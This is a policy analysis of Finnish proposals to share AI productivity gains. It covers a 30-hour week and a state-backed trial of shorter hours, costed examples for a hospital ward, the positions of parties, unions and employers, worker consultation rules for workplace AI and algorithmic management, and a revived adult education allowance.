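Higher hourly labour costs could also speed up automation. Suppose a customer service employee costs 20 euros an hour and an AI system can do the same work for 22 euros, so the employer keeps the employee. If a 30-hour week at full pay raises the employee's cost to 25 euros an hour, the AI system becomes cheaper. In Portugal, job losses and productivity gains were larger in industries that used a lot of capital, and Asai and colleagues think employers there replaced labour with machines where they could. With AI, employers could do the same in office work.

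The size of the proposed cut adds to the risk. Carry and colleagues list 11 national reforms since 1983, including one adopted in Mexico this year. None went below 35 hours or cut the week by as much as a fifth, as the party's 30-hour goal would. In Portugal, employment fell by about a third of a percent for each 1 percent rise in hourly pay. At the same rate, Finland would lose about 8 percent of its jobs if hourly pay rose 25 percent. This estimate is only a warning, because no country has tested such a large change at once. The risk would be much smaller if productivity had already risen enough to keep unit labour costs steady.

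Most of this evidence comes from growing economies, but KT, which represents Finland's public-sector employers, describes the country's GDP per head as stagnant since 2008. In a slump, a company's sales depend more on demand than on its costs, so the assumption of a fixed amount of work is closer to the truth for a while. A temporary cut in hours could then prevent some dismissals, but a permanent legal limit would still apply after demand had recovered.

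A French-style subsidy might prevent the job losses. If the subsidised jobs paid an average gross wage of 40,000 euros, a subsidy at the French rate would cost about 25,000 euros a year for each job saved, or 250 million euros for 10,000 jobs. Saving those jobs would not reduce unemployment below its current level. Parliament is looking for savings, and the state could probably help more unemployed people by spending the same money on hiring or training them directly.

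### What a shorter week would cost a hospital ward

Studies of private companies are little help in estimating what a shorter week would cost hospitals. Batut and colleagues left out health, social work and education, and the Finnish estimate by Markkanen and colleagues covers only goods exports. A factory can respond to higher costs by producing less, but a hospital that did so would have to turn patients away. Because hospitals have to replace the missing hours, public care is the one place where a shorter week would almost certainly create jobs, though they would be hard to pay for and fill.

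A ward that needs five nurses on duty at all times has to cover 840 nursing hours a week (5 × 168). If holidays, illness and training take up a fifth of contracted time, a nurse on a 37.5-hour contract works an average of 30 hours a week, and the ward needs 28 nurses. On a 30-hour contract, each nurse works an average of 24 hours, and the ward needs 35.

If a nurse costs the employer 50,000 euros a year, the seven additional posts raise the ward's annual wage bill by 350,000 euros, from 1.4 million to 1.75 million. The 50,000 euro figure is illustrative, but the increase is 25 percent whatever a nurse costs.

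| Response to the 30-hour week | Nurses employed | Nurses on duty | Change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire at full pay | 35 | 5 | +25% |
| Hire, with a 7.5% pay cut for everyone | 35 | 5 | +16% |
| Hire nobody and use overtime | 28 | 5 | +30% |
| Hire nobody and reduce cover | 28 | 4 | None |

The pay cut in the second row is about as large as in the Finnish municipal trials of the 1990s. The overtime row is based on the ward paying one and a half times the new hourly rate. Overtime is the most expensive option, and the nurses end up working their old hours.

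In the earlier nurse example, the time AI saves on records would reduce the number of nurses needed from 35 to about 33, but only if the ward could turn the saved minutes into fewer people on duty. At night it would still need all five nurses. Lower sick leave might help more. If absences fell from 20 to 18 percent of contracted time, the ward would save about one post.

The effect on public finances also depends on where the new nurses come from. If all seven had been unemployed, and each had cost the public 20,000 euros a year in benefits and lost taxes, the net cost would fall from 350,000 euros to 210,000. If they came from another public ward, the state would save nothing and that ward would have seven vacancies. Hiring from another ward is more likely while nurses are scarce, because training a new one takes more than three years.

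*A four-day week for local government* (Calvert Jump and Garcia, 2026) reports that South Cambridgeshire District Council in England, with just under 750 employees, saved £371,500 a year after moving to a four-day week, because it relied less on agency and temporary staff. The think tank that published the report favours the four-day week, and a district council doesn't have to staff hospital wards at night. But a Finnish care employer that depends on expensive agency nurses could save money in the same way if shorter hours persuaded people to take permanent posts.

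For the ward in the example, though, shorter hours would have to attract one extra nurse for every four it employs now to maintain the current level of care. Under a national reform, every other round-the-clock ward would be competing for the same nurses at the same time. If the Left Alliance wants care workers to have a 30-hour week, it would need to train and recruit the extra staff before the hours fall, or shorten hours much more slowly in care than in offices.

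## Who could shorten working hours in Finland, and who supports it

Parliament could shorten the normal week for almost everyone by lowering the weekly limit in the Working Hours Act. Within that limit, unions and employers negotiate most employees' actual hours in collective agreements. The Left Alliance's ideas involve both legislation and collective bargaining. Only the trial has a realistic chance of going ahead in the next parliamentary term, and it will probably depend on the Social Democrats, who favour shorter hours but do not treat them as urgent.

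### What the law and the agreements each decide

The legal limit on normal working time is 40 hours a week, according to *SDP tuki velkajarrua selvin lukemin* (2026), an article in Demokraatti, a magazine close to the Social Democratic Party (SDP). Longer weeks are allowed, but hours above the limit count as overtime, which costs the employer more.

Collective agreements often set a working week below the legal limit. In Ahtela's comparison for 2010, salaried staff in industry normally worked 37.5 hours and municipal office staff 36.25. If parliament lowered the limit to 37.5 hours, neither group would gain free time. A limit of 30 hours would shorten the week by 10 hours for someone who now works 40, but by only 6.25 hours for municipal office staff.

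Many employers must follow a collective agreement they did not sign, because an agreement that a special board finds representative of its sector binds every employer in that sector. This rule is called general applicability (yleissitovuus). According to *Työmarkkinat ja sosiaaliturva 2030* (2026), the labour market programme of the Finnish entrepreneurs' federation Suomen Yrittäjät, about 50,000 employers follow an agreement because of general applicability and about 20,000 because they belong to an employers' association. About 20,000 more are outside the system, and for them the law is the only general limit on working hours.

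The federation wants to restrict general applicability to minimum pay. On working hours, the 50,000 employers would then have to follow only the law, so a company could offer new employees a 40-hour week where the sector's agreement sets 37.5. Unions could no longer shorten the week at those companies by negotiating with the employers' association. If the next government adopts this idea, the weekly hours set in the Act will matter much more than they do now.

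A lower legal limit on working hours would not by itself protect workers' pay. In its March paper, the Left Alliance promises to protect earnings as part of its aim for collective bargaining, but does not mention pay in its point about a 30-hour law. Without a further rule, an hourly paid worker who went from 40 hours to 30 would lose a quarter of their wages. To prevent this, Finland would need a ban on reducing monthly pay, like Portugal's, or new agreements with higher hourly rates.

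Unions and employers can change working hours by agreement without a change in the law. The 2016 Competitiveness Pact added 24 hours to the working year without extra pay, while the legal limit stayed at 40 hours a week. Unions and employers in each sector had to put the extra time into their own agreements. The food workers' union, SEL, stayed outside the pact, and its members did not have to work longer, as its chair pointed out in Kansan Uutiset. Employers in any sector could likewise refuse to join a central deal to shorten hours.

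### What each proposal would require

| Proposal | Who decides | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed trial | Government and parliament, with willing employers | Money in the budget and probably a temporary law |
| Gradual cuts without loss of earnings | Unions and employers in each sector | New collective agreements |
| Pay supplement for part-time work | Parliament | A new law |
| 30-hour legal maximum in the 2030s | Parliament | A change to the Working Hours Act and a rule on pay |

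Employers can already offer a shorter week, so a trial doesn't require a change to the Working Hours Act. It does need a way to pay for the lost hours, and a state subsidy might require a temporary law, as in the municipal trials of the 1990s. The state would also need a new law to assign public workplaces to shorter hours at random instead of asking for volunteers.

The March paper calls for shorter hours to be an aim in all collective bargaining, but political parties don't take part in those negotiations. A government could seek shorter hours for state staff as their employer. In private companies, it could only encourage employers and unions to agree on them, perhaps by offering tax cuts, as Finnish governments have done in past central agreements.

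The part-time supplement is meant to reduce underemployment and involuntary part-time work. It would make short contracts more expensive, which would give employers a reason to offer more hours. But it could conflict with the 30-hour law. A shop assistant on a 30-hour contract might receive the supplement at first, then lose it when 30 hours became the full-time norm. Their pay would fall unless their hourly wage rose at the same time.

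### The case from unions and the opposition

This year's argument over working hours began in April, when SAK's chair, Jarkko Eloranta, predicted in a newspaper interview that the working week might become shorter after the mid-2030s. The former head of the employers' confederation EK responded by proposing to abolish some weekday public holidays, and the head of Suomen Yrittäjät suggested something similar. Demokraatti's *Tässä käydään ihan perinteistä tulonjakotaistelua* (2026) traces Eloranta's May speech to this exchange. Eloranta denied coordinating the speech with the left-wing parties, although Koskela backed his call for trials the same day.

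In his speech *Puhe SAK:n edustajiston kokouksessa 21.5.2026*, Eloranta (2026) argued mainly from fairness, asking why people should not see some of the benefit in their time and their ability to cope if technology raises productivity. He also accepted that no single model suits every sector and that the change cannot happen at once. He wants trials so that evidence can replace what he called purely ideological debate.

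SAK has no design for such a trial. Eloranta told Demokraatti that the confederation wants the government, unions and employers to prepare one together during the next term, with pay unchanged in principle. SAK had already called for a large trial of 80 percent working time before the 2023 election, according to Verkkouutiset's *SAK:n Jarkko Eloranta HS:lle*. In the April interview, Eloranta also said that union membership might soon fall below half of employees, and that aims such as shorter hours could raise the unions' profile. Falling membership also makes it harder for unions to win shorter hours through bargaining alone.

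SAK's more developed proposal is a part-time supplement (osa-aikalisä) for a limited group of older employees, which is different from the supplement in the March paper. They could cut their hours by up to 20 percent, and the supplement would replace part of the lost income. Someone who planned to work full time for five more years could work the same total hours by moving to 80 percent and staying for six and a quarter years. Those extra 15 months are plausible for a person who would otherwise burn out. The same reasoning works badly for a whole career, because someone who worked 32 hours a week instead of 37.5 would have to add almost seven years to a 40-year career to work as many hours.

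Pro, a union for salaried employees, has the most detailed plan for a trial. In May it asked the next government to test a 32-hour week at hundreds of workplaces, according to Demokraatti's *Pro* (2026). Pro cited Iceland, saying most employees there can choose a four-day week, but the Icelandic trials shortened the week only to 35 or 36 hours.

In November, Pro gave details of the trial it wants, which would last one or two years and include about 5,000 people from private and public employers that volunteered. The state would run it with unions and employers and pay compensation equal to 20 percent of wages. Pro estimates the cost at 30 to 40 million euros a year, based on earlier calculations by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, according to Demokraatti's *Ammattiliitto Pro* (2026). Like the Left Alliance, Pro wants to know whether productivity gains from technology could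 pay for shorter hours. It also wants the trial to cover how work is organised, so that employees don't simply have to work faster.

The cost comes to between 6,000 and 8,000 euros per participant, which is reasonable for a trial. But the 20 percent subsidy matches a cut from 40 hours to 32, and going from 37.5 hours to 32 cuts working time by only 14.7 percent. The employer would then pay 80 percent of the wage for 85 percent of the hours, so each hour would cost about 6 percent less, even with no gain in productivity. Employers would have good reason to volunteer, but the trial would provide little evidence of whether they could afford the shorter week without the subsidy. Compensation in line with the lost hours would cost 22 to 29 million euros if everyone came from a 37.5-hour week. The state could also reduce the subsidy in the second year to see which employers continued.

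Other unions support the general idea. STTK backs trials and wants to discuss shorter days or weeks sector by sector, according to Demokraatti's *STTK:n selvitys* (2026). SEL joined the call for a debate in October. Öystilä (2026), in *Nyt on oikea aika puhua työajan lyhentämisestä*, began the union's case by noting that one in ten people in the Finnish workforce is looking for a job. Suomen Yrittäjät, which opposes shorter hours, also puts unemployment at about 10 percent.

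Among the parties, the Greens are closest to the Left Alliance. Their October list of 14 measures on AI, *Ihminen ensin* (Vihreät 2026), proposes sharing the value that AI creates through basic income and shorter working hours. They fear that otherwise the gains will go to a few people and make it harder for everyone else to improve their position through work. In the longer version on their website, the Greens also want to use time saved in public services for care and customer service, and they expect AI to slow the growth of health and social care costs. They would have to choose between these uses in a government programme.

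The SDP's position matters more because the party is the largest in opposition. In May its congress voted to adopt the long-term aim of lowering the legal limit on working hours below 40 a week, arguing that employees should get some of the gains from productivity growth as free time. The party leader, Antti Lindtman, said this would depend on lasting productivity growth and on the government, unions and employers agreeing how to proceed. He told Demokraatti that the most important task now was to find work for the unemployed.

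The SDP shares the Left Alliance's aim of changing the law but has set no figure or date, and its conditions give employers considerable power to delay the change. Sanna Marin of the SDP proposed a four-day week and a six-hour day in August 2019 and raised the idea again as prime minister two years later, but no general cut in hours followed.

### The case from employers and the governing parties

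Suomen Yrittäjät argues that Finland needs more work because its working-age population is shrinking and workers have to pay for public services. Its programme cites an OECD figure of 1,499 hours worked per employed person in 2023, which is low by international standards. Full-time employees also have one of the shortest working weeks in Europe. Finland ranks slightly higher when part-time workers are included, because Finnish women mostly work full time.

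This is a good argument against permanently cutting hours without a matching rise in productivity, but a less convincing one for longer hours now. When a tenth of the workforce is looking for a job and companies lack customers, companies can get more work done by hiring, and longer hours for existing staff may reduce the need to hire. The shortage of workers is a more serious problem in care and over the coming decades.

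On 1 September, a few days after the Left Alliance published its packages, Suomen Yrittäjät asked the government to use its budget session to begin a study of longer annual working hours. The options were to make some weekday holidays unpaid, move them to weekends, or shorten long holidays in the public sector. Demokraatti's *Yrittäjien ehdotus poltti kansanedustajan päreet* (2026) reports the response of Paula Werning, an SDP member of parliament and a nurse who has done three-shift work. She said that free time is not a resource the employer has left unused, and that tired public employees need their holidays to recover.

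The federation says these changes would not affect hourly pay or raise employers' wage costs, and notes that Denmark abolished a public holiday to increase working time. But an employee who works an extra day for the same monthly salary earns less per hour. Unions can fairly call that a pay cut, just as employers can call a shorter week at full pay a wage increase.

Small companies have a more practical objection to a 30-hour law. Businesses with fewer than ten people make up 96 percent of Finnish companies outside farming, forestry and fishing, and employ about a fifth of private-sector staff. A large company can combine the lost hours into full-time posts, but a shop with two employees on 37.5 hours would lose just 15 hours of work a week. It would have to find someone who wanted a 15-hour job, close earlier, or leave the owner to fill the gap.

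EK's main concern is growth. Its *Kasvu takaa tulevaisuuden* (2026) estimates that an extra percentage point of annual growth would raise about 66 billion euros in additional tax revenue over ten years. The confederation wants public administration to use AI to provide better services at lower cost. On this view, the state should save the money that AI frees up or spend it on services, and private companies should use their gain to grow. A 30-hour week would turn much of that gain into free time instead.

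EK's opponents say it also wants to change working time. In Demokraatti's *SAK* (2026), Eloranta says EK wants to let employers order longer days and to end overtime supplements and paid weekday holidays. Kansan Uutiset's *Teollisuusliitto selvitti* says that EK would turn Epiphany and Ascension Day into ordinary working days. When both fall on weekdays, that would add 15 or 16 hours to the year, about two-thirds as much as the Competitiveness Pact added. Ending overtime supplements could matter more for a 30-hour law, because employers could then keep people at work for 37.5 hours and pay the ordinary rate for the last 7.5.

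The clearest opponent within the government is the finance minister, Riikka Purra of the Finns Party. Responding to Pro's plan in November, she said people who work a full week would be paying for other people's shorter one. In her view, productivity does not automatically rise when hours fall by a fifth. She argued that companies would raise prices, cut jobs or lose out to competitors, while the public sector would need more debt, higher taxes or further cuts. She said organisations are free to try a four-day week with their own money.

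Purra's objection is much stronger against a permanent subsidy than against a trial. Finland has more than two million employees, so Pro's trial would cost less than 20 euros a year for each of them. If the state paid the same compensation for two million people, it would cost 12 to 16 billion euros a year, more than the 8 to 11 billion euros of savings that parties were discussing in August. A general cut in working hours therefore can't rely on a subsidy like this. But a state-funded trial might answer Purra's question about productivity, and employers who pay for their own trials have little reason to include a comparison group or publish poor results.

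The governing parties are less united on longer hours. In June the Finns Party's secretary, Harri Vuorenpää, said that moving some weekday holidays to weekends could help small businesses. The chair of the party's parliamentary group was more critical of the entrepreneurs' proposals, and the other large parties showed little enthusiasm for moving holidays, according to MTV Uutiset's *Perussuomalaisilta niin vihreätä kuin punaista valoa arkipyhien siirrolle*.

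Prime Minister Orpo told parliament that cutting overtime pay "wouldn't even cross my mind", Koskela reported in *Kansan Uutiset*. She didn't believe him, saying his party had hidden most of its plans for working life before the last election. In June, the Industrial Union asked the National Coalition Party to promise not to lengthen working hours in the next term. Eloranta, who is not neutral, said the governing parties had treated shorter hours as impossible and leaned towards longer ones.

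### From the April election to a trial

The election is in April 2027, and both sides want voters to see it as a choice about working life. For the SDP, Näkkäläjärvi (2026) wrote in *Tämä jäi käteen SDP:n puoluekokouksesta* that the next term should be the turn of ordinary hard-working people, and that people must get jobs. MTV Uutiset reported in *Antti Lindtman avasi puoluekokouksen* that the SDP was leading the polls when its congress met in May. A lead eleven months before the vote is weak evidence of the result, but it makes a government led by Lindtman a serious possibility.

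A more recent survey, conducted in November by EVA, a think tank funded by Finnish business, covered priorities rather than parties. It had about 2,000 respondents, according to Demokraatti's *Eva* (2026). Five in six wanted the next government to focus more on employment, including 53 percent who wanted it to focus much more. Stopping the growth of public debt had ranked first before the 2023 election, but the share who wanted at least a little more emphasis on it had fallen to 53 percent.

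These priorities make an expensive employment policy somewhat easier to defend, but they aren't a particular reason to choose shorter hours, which have rarely created jobs when introduced nationwide. The Left Alliance would have a stronger case if it presented the trial as a way to reduce burnout and help people stay in work. Three in four respondents also wanted more emphasis on health care and care for older people, where a shorter week would be hardest to staff.

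After the election, the parties that want to govern together negotiate a programme for the term. The Left Alliance, the Greens and the SDP won 67 of parliament's 200 seats in 2023, so even after large gains they would probably need another partner. The trial that Koskela has promised to raise would compete in these talks with her party's more urgent demands, such as the adult education allowance.

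Money will be tight even under a left-leaning government. The SDP's May congress reaffirmed its support for the debt brake. On 21 November Lindtman said his party would make half of the next term's budget adjustment through spending cuts and half through extra revenue, without raising income tax for low and middle earners. All of the party's measures would aim to create jobs and raise employment, according to Demokraatti's *SDP:n Lindtmanilta lupaus* (2026). A trial costing 30 to 40 million euros a year could fit into such a budget, but the Left Alliance would have to explain why the money shouldn't go directly to employment services.

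Unions and employers can influence the next government's programme before the coalition talks begin. In October, EK, KT and the three union confederations, SAK, STTK and Akava, published a joint text on pensions for it (SAK, *Järjestöjen yhteinen ehdotus seuraavan hallituksen ohjelman työeläkepoliittiseksi kirjaukseksi*, 2026). A similar text on working hours would be much harder to agree on, because employers want longer hours and unions want shorter ones. In April, Suomen Yrittäjät asked for the study of longer hours to be done during the current term, so that the options would be ready for the talks (*Yrittäjät kehysriiheen*, 2026).

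The easiest compromise might be SAK's supplement for older employees, perhaps with a small trial in shift work. Employers want people to retire later, and unions want older employees to be able to cope with their work. Employers would find a general trial of a 32-hour week harder to accept, because they would expect unions to use good results in the next bargaining round.

A line in the programme would only be a political commitment, so the government would still have to prepare the trial, preferably with unions and employers, and ask parliament for the money and any temporary law. The ministry's existing calculations would save some work. If funding began in the 2028 budget and the trial ran for two years, the results would arrive in 2030 at the earliest. The following election is due in 2031, so a later parliament would almost certainly decide on any 30-hour law based on those results.

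If the Left Alliance stays in opposition, it can put the trial in its alternative budget again, but the majority can vote it down. Unions could still negotiate shorter hours in individual sectors, and employers could run trials at their own expense, as Purra suggested.

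## Workers' say over AI and support for retraining

Finnish employers are introducing AI now, years before a trial of shorter hours could produce results. The second package, on workers' say and retraining, is meant for this interim period. Pekonen told KU that using AI to create new and meaningful tasks requires both cooperation at workplaces and opportunities to update skills. Finnish law already requires employers to inform and consult staff about many changes, so giving workers a share in decisions would have to go further than that to make a difference.

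### What employers must already do

The main law, the Co-operation Act (yhteistoimintalaki), requires larger employers to hold regular dialogue with staff representatives on matters such as the company's prospects, working practices and skills. An employer considering dismissals, or major changes to people's tasks or working-time arrangements, must also hold change negotiations before it decides. It must negotiate in good faith but does not need the staff's agreement.

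Suppose a retail chain with 120 employees wants an AI system that forecasts customer numbers and draws up rosters. Management chooses the system, but because it will change working practices, the plan belongs in the regular dialogue, where staff representatives can ask questions and make proposals. If the new rosters would greatly change people's working times, or if the chain wants to dismiss the people who now plan shifts, it must hold change negotiations first.

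Data protection law adds other duties. If the system records how fast each cashier works, it counts as technical monitoring, so the employer must discuss its purpose and methods with staff before introducing it. The employer may collect only data that are directly necessary for the employment relationship, even if the employee consents to more. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer must also assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high.

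The EU AI Act treats some workplace systems as high-risk, including those that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. From December 2027, employers will have to inform staff and their representatives before using such a system. A system that gives slow cashiers fewer evening shifts would probably count as high-risk, but one that only matches staff numbers to expected customer numbers might not.

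Once the system is running, individual employees have some power to refuse changes to their shifts. The employer must publish the roster at least a week ahead and can then change it only with the employee's consent or for a weighty reason. If the software proposes moving a cashier's shift from Friday to Saturday because of a new forecast, she can usually refuse.

The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. But a manager often approves what the software recommends. Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) points out that it can be hard to establish how much a human intervened.

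| Step | Employer's duty | Position of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a system that changes working practices | Discuss it in the regular dialogue | Consulted |
| Monitoring employees | Discuss the purpose and methods, then announce them | Consulted, then told |
| Major changes to tasks or working times, or dismissals | Hold change negotiations before deciding | Consulted |
| Starting to use a high-risk AI system, from December 2027 | Inform staff and their representatives | Told |
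| Changing a published roster | Get consent or have a weighty reason | Can usually refuse |
| Significant decision by software alone | Avoid it unless an exception applies | Can object, or ask for human review |

Employees can therefore refuse some of the system's results, but they can't stop their employer from using it. The cashier can keep her Friday shift this week, but the software will suggest a similar change next week.

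### What a share in decisions would add

KU's report does not specify whether employees would have a vote, a veto or only a stronger right to be heard. The group's 2024 paper relied on a stronger interpretation of the existing law, which suggests earlier and more serious consultation rather than a veto. German law goes further by requiring employers to get the agreement of the works council, an elected staff body, before introducing technology that can monitor employees.

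At the retail chain, even the weaker version could change the result if staff were involved before the company signed a contract with the supplier. They could ask for a minimum shift length or reject a misleading performance measure. Playtech gives the example of counting the customer requests an employee closes, which doesn't measure how difficult they were. Such changes may be expensive or impossible after the purchase.

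Staff representatives could also negotiate over the time the system saves. If it saves a shift planner ten hours a week, the chain could cut the post, give the planner other work or shorten the working week. The first package depends on that choice, and under the current duty to consult, management makes it.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) also wants workers to have a right to understandable information about the systems that affect them, a role in assessing the effects, and human review of important automated decisions, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of SAK and STTK, asks whether an employer can hold employees responsible for AI's mistakes if they have no time to check what it produces. An agreement made before the system comes into use could set aside time for checking and settle who is responsible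 for errors.

Finnish employers have accepted part of this in principle. EK, KT and the state's employer office are among the signatories to the central labour market organisations' joint paper of March 2025. In it, the organisations encourage staff participation as early as the planning, development and trial stages of AI. They argue that participation helps prevent rights violations and make effective use of the technology. However, they only encourage it, so an employer that ignores the paper breaks no rule.

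Making worker participation a legal duty is more controversial. In *Pro-worker AI*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes unions and employers, calls for an EU law to enforce dialogue on AI at work. It also wants employers to give workers' representatives the risk assessment required by data protection law. Members of its employers' group proposed a counter-opinion, which the committee rejected by 136 votes to 112.

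### Evidence that consultation matters

Many employees know little about the digital systems used to manage them. Demokraatti reports that in a Eurobarometer survey cited by the ETUC, 62 percent of respondents knew that their employer used digital technology to manage work, but only 18 percent said they had received a detailed explanation. The figures cover all digital management, not just AI.

The most direct evidence on consultation comes from an OECD experiment in three German firms. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* reports that consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from the technology and improved job quality. This suggests that consultation need not reduce those gains, but it does not show that consultation increases them. Three firms are a small sample, and German managers may be more used to negotiating with staff over technology.

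A Eurofound study cited by Social Europe links algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The study found an association, so stressful workplaces may simply monitor their staff more. Still, it gives employees a good reason to want a say over monitoring in particular. In an October survey of small and medium-sized EU companies, 42 percent used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 percent named performance monitoring among their current uses.

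Even among highly educated staff in Finland, only a small group is responsible for introducing AI, according to TEK, a union for engineers and other academic professionals in technology. Tampere University's *AI transforms work in Finland* reports that many employees see AI as a threat to their professional identity, and that support from their organisation and colleagues is important in helping them adapt. This is a reason to involve and train staff, although an employer can provide such support without giving them any power over decisions.

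This evidence is good enough to justify consulting workers early, which costs little compared with a badly chosen system, but it doesn't show whether a veto would work better because it is too limited.

### The government's changes to the Co-operation Act

The Orpo government has moved in the opposite direction, raising the Act's general threshold from 20 employees to 50 and shortening change negotiations from July 2025. When the government introduced the bill, Arto Satonen, then labour minister, said it would save companies 33 million euros by reducing administration. Koskela replied in Kansan Uutiset that about 24 million euros of this came from the pay of employees facing dismissal, because their employers could stop paying them sooner. If both figures are right, companies would save only about 9 million euros on administration.

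If the retail chain had 40 employees instead of 120, it would not have to hold the same dialogue about its AI system or negotiate over ordinary changes to rosters. It would still have to hear its staff before introducing monitoring, because that duty in data protection law also applies to smaller employers. For the second package to cover workplaces this small, the next government would need to lower the threshold again or write a separate rule on AI, neither of which appears in KU's report.

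### The planned EU rules and the platform-work bill

As part of a Quality Jobs Act, the European Commission plans rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate tasks, set shifts or assess performance. Its second consultation with unions and employers ended on 28 September. The ideas include transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push for* (2026). The Commission aimed to present its proposal by the end of 2026, which governments and the European Parliament would then have to agree on.

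The new act is meant to fill gaps between existing laws. Social Europe notes that an employer can follow the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The AI Act does not cover every management tool, since some use simple formulas rather than AI. The EU's Platform Work Directive has stronger rules on algorithmic management, but they apply only to work done through digital platforms such as the food delivery company Wolt.

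Besides transparency, the European Parliament wants people to supervise all algorithmic decisions at work and a ban on access to data on workers' psychological state, location and private communications, according to elDiarioAR's *La Unión Europea evalúa una ley para limitar los algoritmos*. Its request does not bind the Commission. If the final act included these limits, they would protect Finnish employees whether or not the Left Alliance entered government.

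On 5 November 2026, the Finnish government gave parliament a bill to implement the Platform Work Directive. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law would presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Suomen Yrittäjät (2026) fears that the presumption could arise too easily, because clients always direct contractors to some extent. It welcomes the decision to exclude taxation and social security.

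Unions have the opposite concern. The union confederation STTK says in *Alustatyödirektiivin täytäntöönpano jää vielä puutteelliseksi* (2026), a response to the July draft, that the threshold is high and that the presumption applies only when authorities handle a case. The presumption does not bind the platform directly. SAK and STTK jointly dissented from the draft.

The same draft contained rules on algorithmic management. These would make automated monitoring and decisions more transparent and require platforms to consider their effects on health and safety, according to the economic affairs ministry's announcement of the draft (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle*, 2026). The government later removed duties that the directive did not require, according to Suomen Yrittäjät.

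In the Left Alliance's release of 19 November, Koskela said the bill still had gaps on algorithmic management, and that its fines of 1,000 to 30,000 euros covered only some duties and would mean almost nothing to large companies. An opinion article in Kansan Uutiset's *Vieraskynä*, by the chair of the party's youth organisation, puts last year's operating profit at DoorDash, Wolt's owner, at 841 million euros. At that rate, DoorDash earns enough to cover the maximum fine in about 19 minutes. A single fine is unlikely to change how a company of that size designs its software, though repeated fines or bad publicity could still hurt it.

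EU countries had until 2 December to implement the directive. Two days later, in Vihreät's *Vihreiden Tiina Elo* (2026), the Green MP Tiina Elo said the bill barely met the directive's requirements. She also cited media reports that Wolt had offered the ministry ready-made legal text. Even a stronger bill would not help the cashier, because she does not work through a platform, but it would give Finnish authorities experience of enforcing rules on algorithmic management before any wider EU law arrives.

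### How the adult education allowance worked

Consultation may influence how AI changes a job, but it cannot help much if the job disappears. For workers in that situation, the Left Alliance wants a new version of the study-leave allowance that ran from 2001 until the end of 2025. *Aikuiskoulutusetuudet* (2026), a review by Työllisyysrahasto, the fund that administered the allowance, describes its rules and users in detail.

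In its final form, the allowance lasted up to 15 months. An employee needed at least eight years of work history and one year in their current job, and had to study at a publicly supervised institution. The amount depended on earlier pay, and wages earned during the leave reduced it. Between 2020 and 2024, about 30,000 people a year received an average of 1,264 euros a month before tax. Self-employed people could get a smaller, fixed amount.

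Of those studying with the allowance, 82 percent were taking a full degree or qualification, and about a third were in health, social care and sport. In a survey of nearly 5,000 recipients, 59 percent said they had been considering changing fields. Of those who gave this as a reason for studying, 68 percent had carried out their plans.

Only 5 percent used the allowance for further vocational training that did not lead to a qualification. It was therefore better suited to an administrator who wanted to become a nurse than to one who needed to learn a new AI tool. Short AI courses make more sense during paid working hours, because few people would take study leave for them.

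### Why the government abolished it

The government announced in its June 2023 programme that it would abolish the allowance, and parliament passed the law in May 2024. The government estimated that this would save 175 million euros a year and bring 10,000 more people into work. It also argued that half the recipients already had a higher education degree and that too few trained for occupations short of workers. Nearly all of the 79 organisations and others that commented on the bill opposed abolition, and many suggested targeting the support better instead.

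The employment estimate mainly reflects fewer people leaving work to study. The fund made about 145,000 monthly payment decisions for employees in 2023, which implies roughly 12,000 people were using the allowance at any one time. If most of them had stayed at work, employment would have risen by about as much as the government predicted. That short-term gain is real, but it excludes any benefit the training might bring later.

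Ending the employee allowance mainly saved money for employers and employees, whose unemployment insurance contributions had paid for all of it since 2017. Työllisyysrahasto says that ending the allowance and a smaller grant for vocational qualifications reduced contributions by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. On a wage of 3,000 euros a month, this is about 6 euros, shared between employer and employee. If the Left Alliance financed a new allowance in the same way, the allowance would take little directly from the state budget but would raise labour costs slightly.

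### What the evaluations found

The later benefits were disappointing on average. In 2018, Antti Kauhanen of the research institute Etla compared recipients with similar people who had not received the allowance. Within four years, 42 percent of recipients had completed a higher qualification than before, compared with 4 percent of the comparison group. Recipients' earnings and employment fell at first. After four years, their earnings had almost caught up with the comparison group's, but their employment was still slightly lower. People with less education and those in the private sector benefited most.

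The allowance may not have caused all of the large difference in qualifications. People applied for it because they wanted to study, and the comparison group may have had no such plans. In a 2023 review for the education ministry, Allan Seuri concluded that the allowance largely supported studies that people would have started anyway. Where degree programmes have limited places, it might also have changed who studied without increasing the total number of students.

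Four years is also a short time to judge a career change, especially when people spend part of it studying. A 2021 Etla study by Kauhanen and Hanna Virtanen followed people who began a new qualification between 2007 and 2009, when they were 35 to 55. It covered adult students in general, not only those on the allowance. Among those who had completed only compulsory school, earnings rose by an average of 13 percent and employment by nearly 10 percentage points. For graduates, the effects were small or negative.

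In that study, the benefits exceeded the costs mainly when people with only compulsory schooling began upper secondary studies early enough. The allowance reached people with only compulsory schooling least. They made up about 1 percent of recipients in 2020–2024 but about 12 percent of the working-age population.

### The new allowance and who would use it

KU's report gives no amount, duration or conditions for the new allowance. The Left Alliance's March paper is slightly more specific and would open the old allowance to people without a long-standing current job. That would help those on temporary contracts, who may be among the first to lose work to AI. The paper does not specify whether applicants would still need eight years of work history, a rule that often excluded people under 30.

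The strongest objection is that the money would again go mostly to people who are already well educated. That is true, but the median past recipient had earned 2,974 euros a month, less than the national median of 3,160 euros in 2024. Many were graduates in modestly paid jobs, and three in four were women.

The party accepts that the people who most need training often do not seek it. The March paper attributes this partly to unrecognised learning difficulties, and proposes that occupational health care and services for unemployed people identify them. It also calls for more learning support, more free courses at open universities and a right for all unemployed jobseekers to study on their own initiative. Money alone cannot help someone who expects to fail the course, so this is a sensible, if partial, answer.

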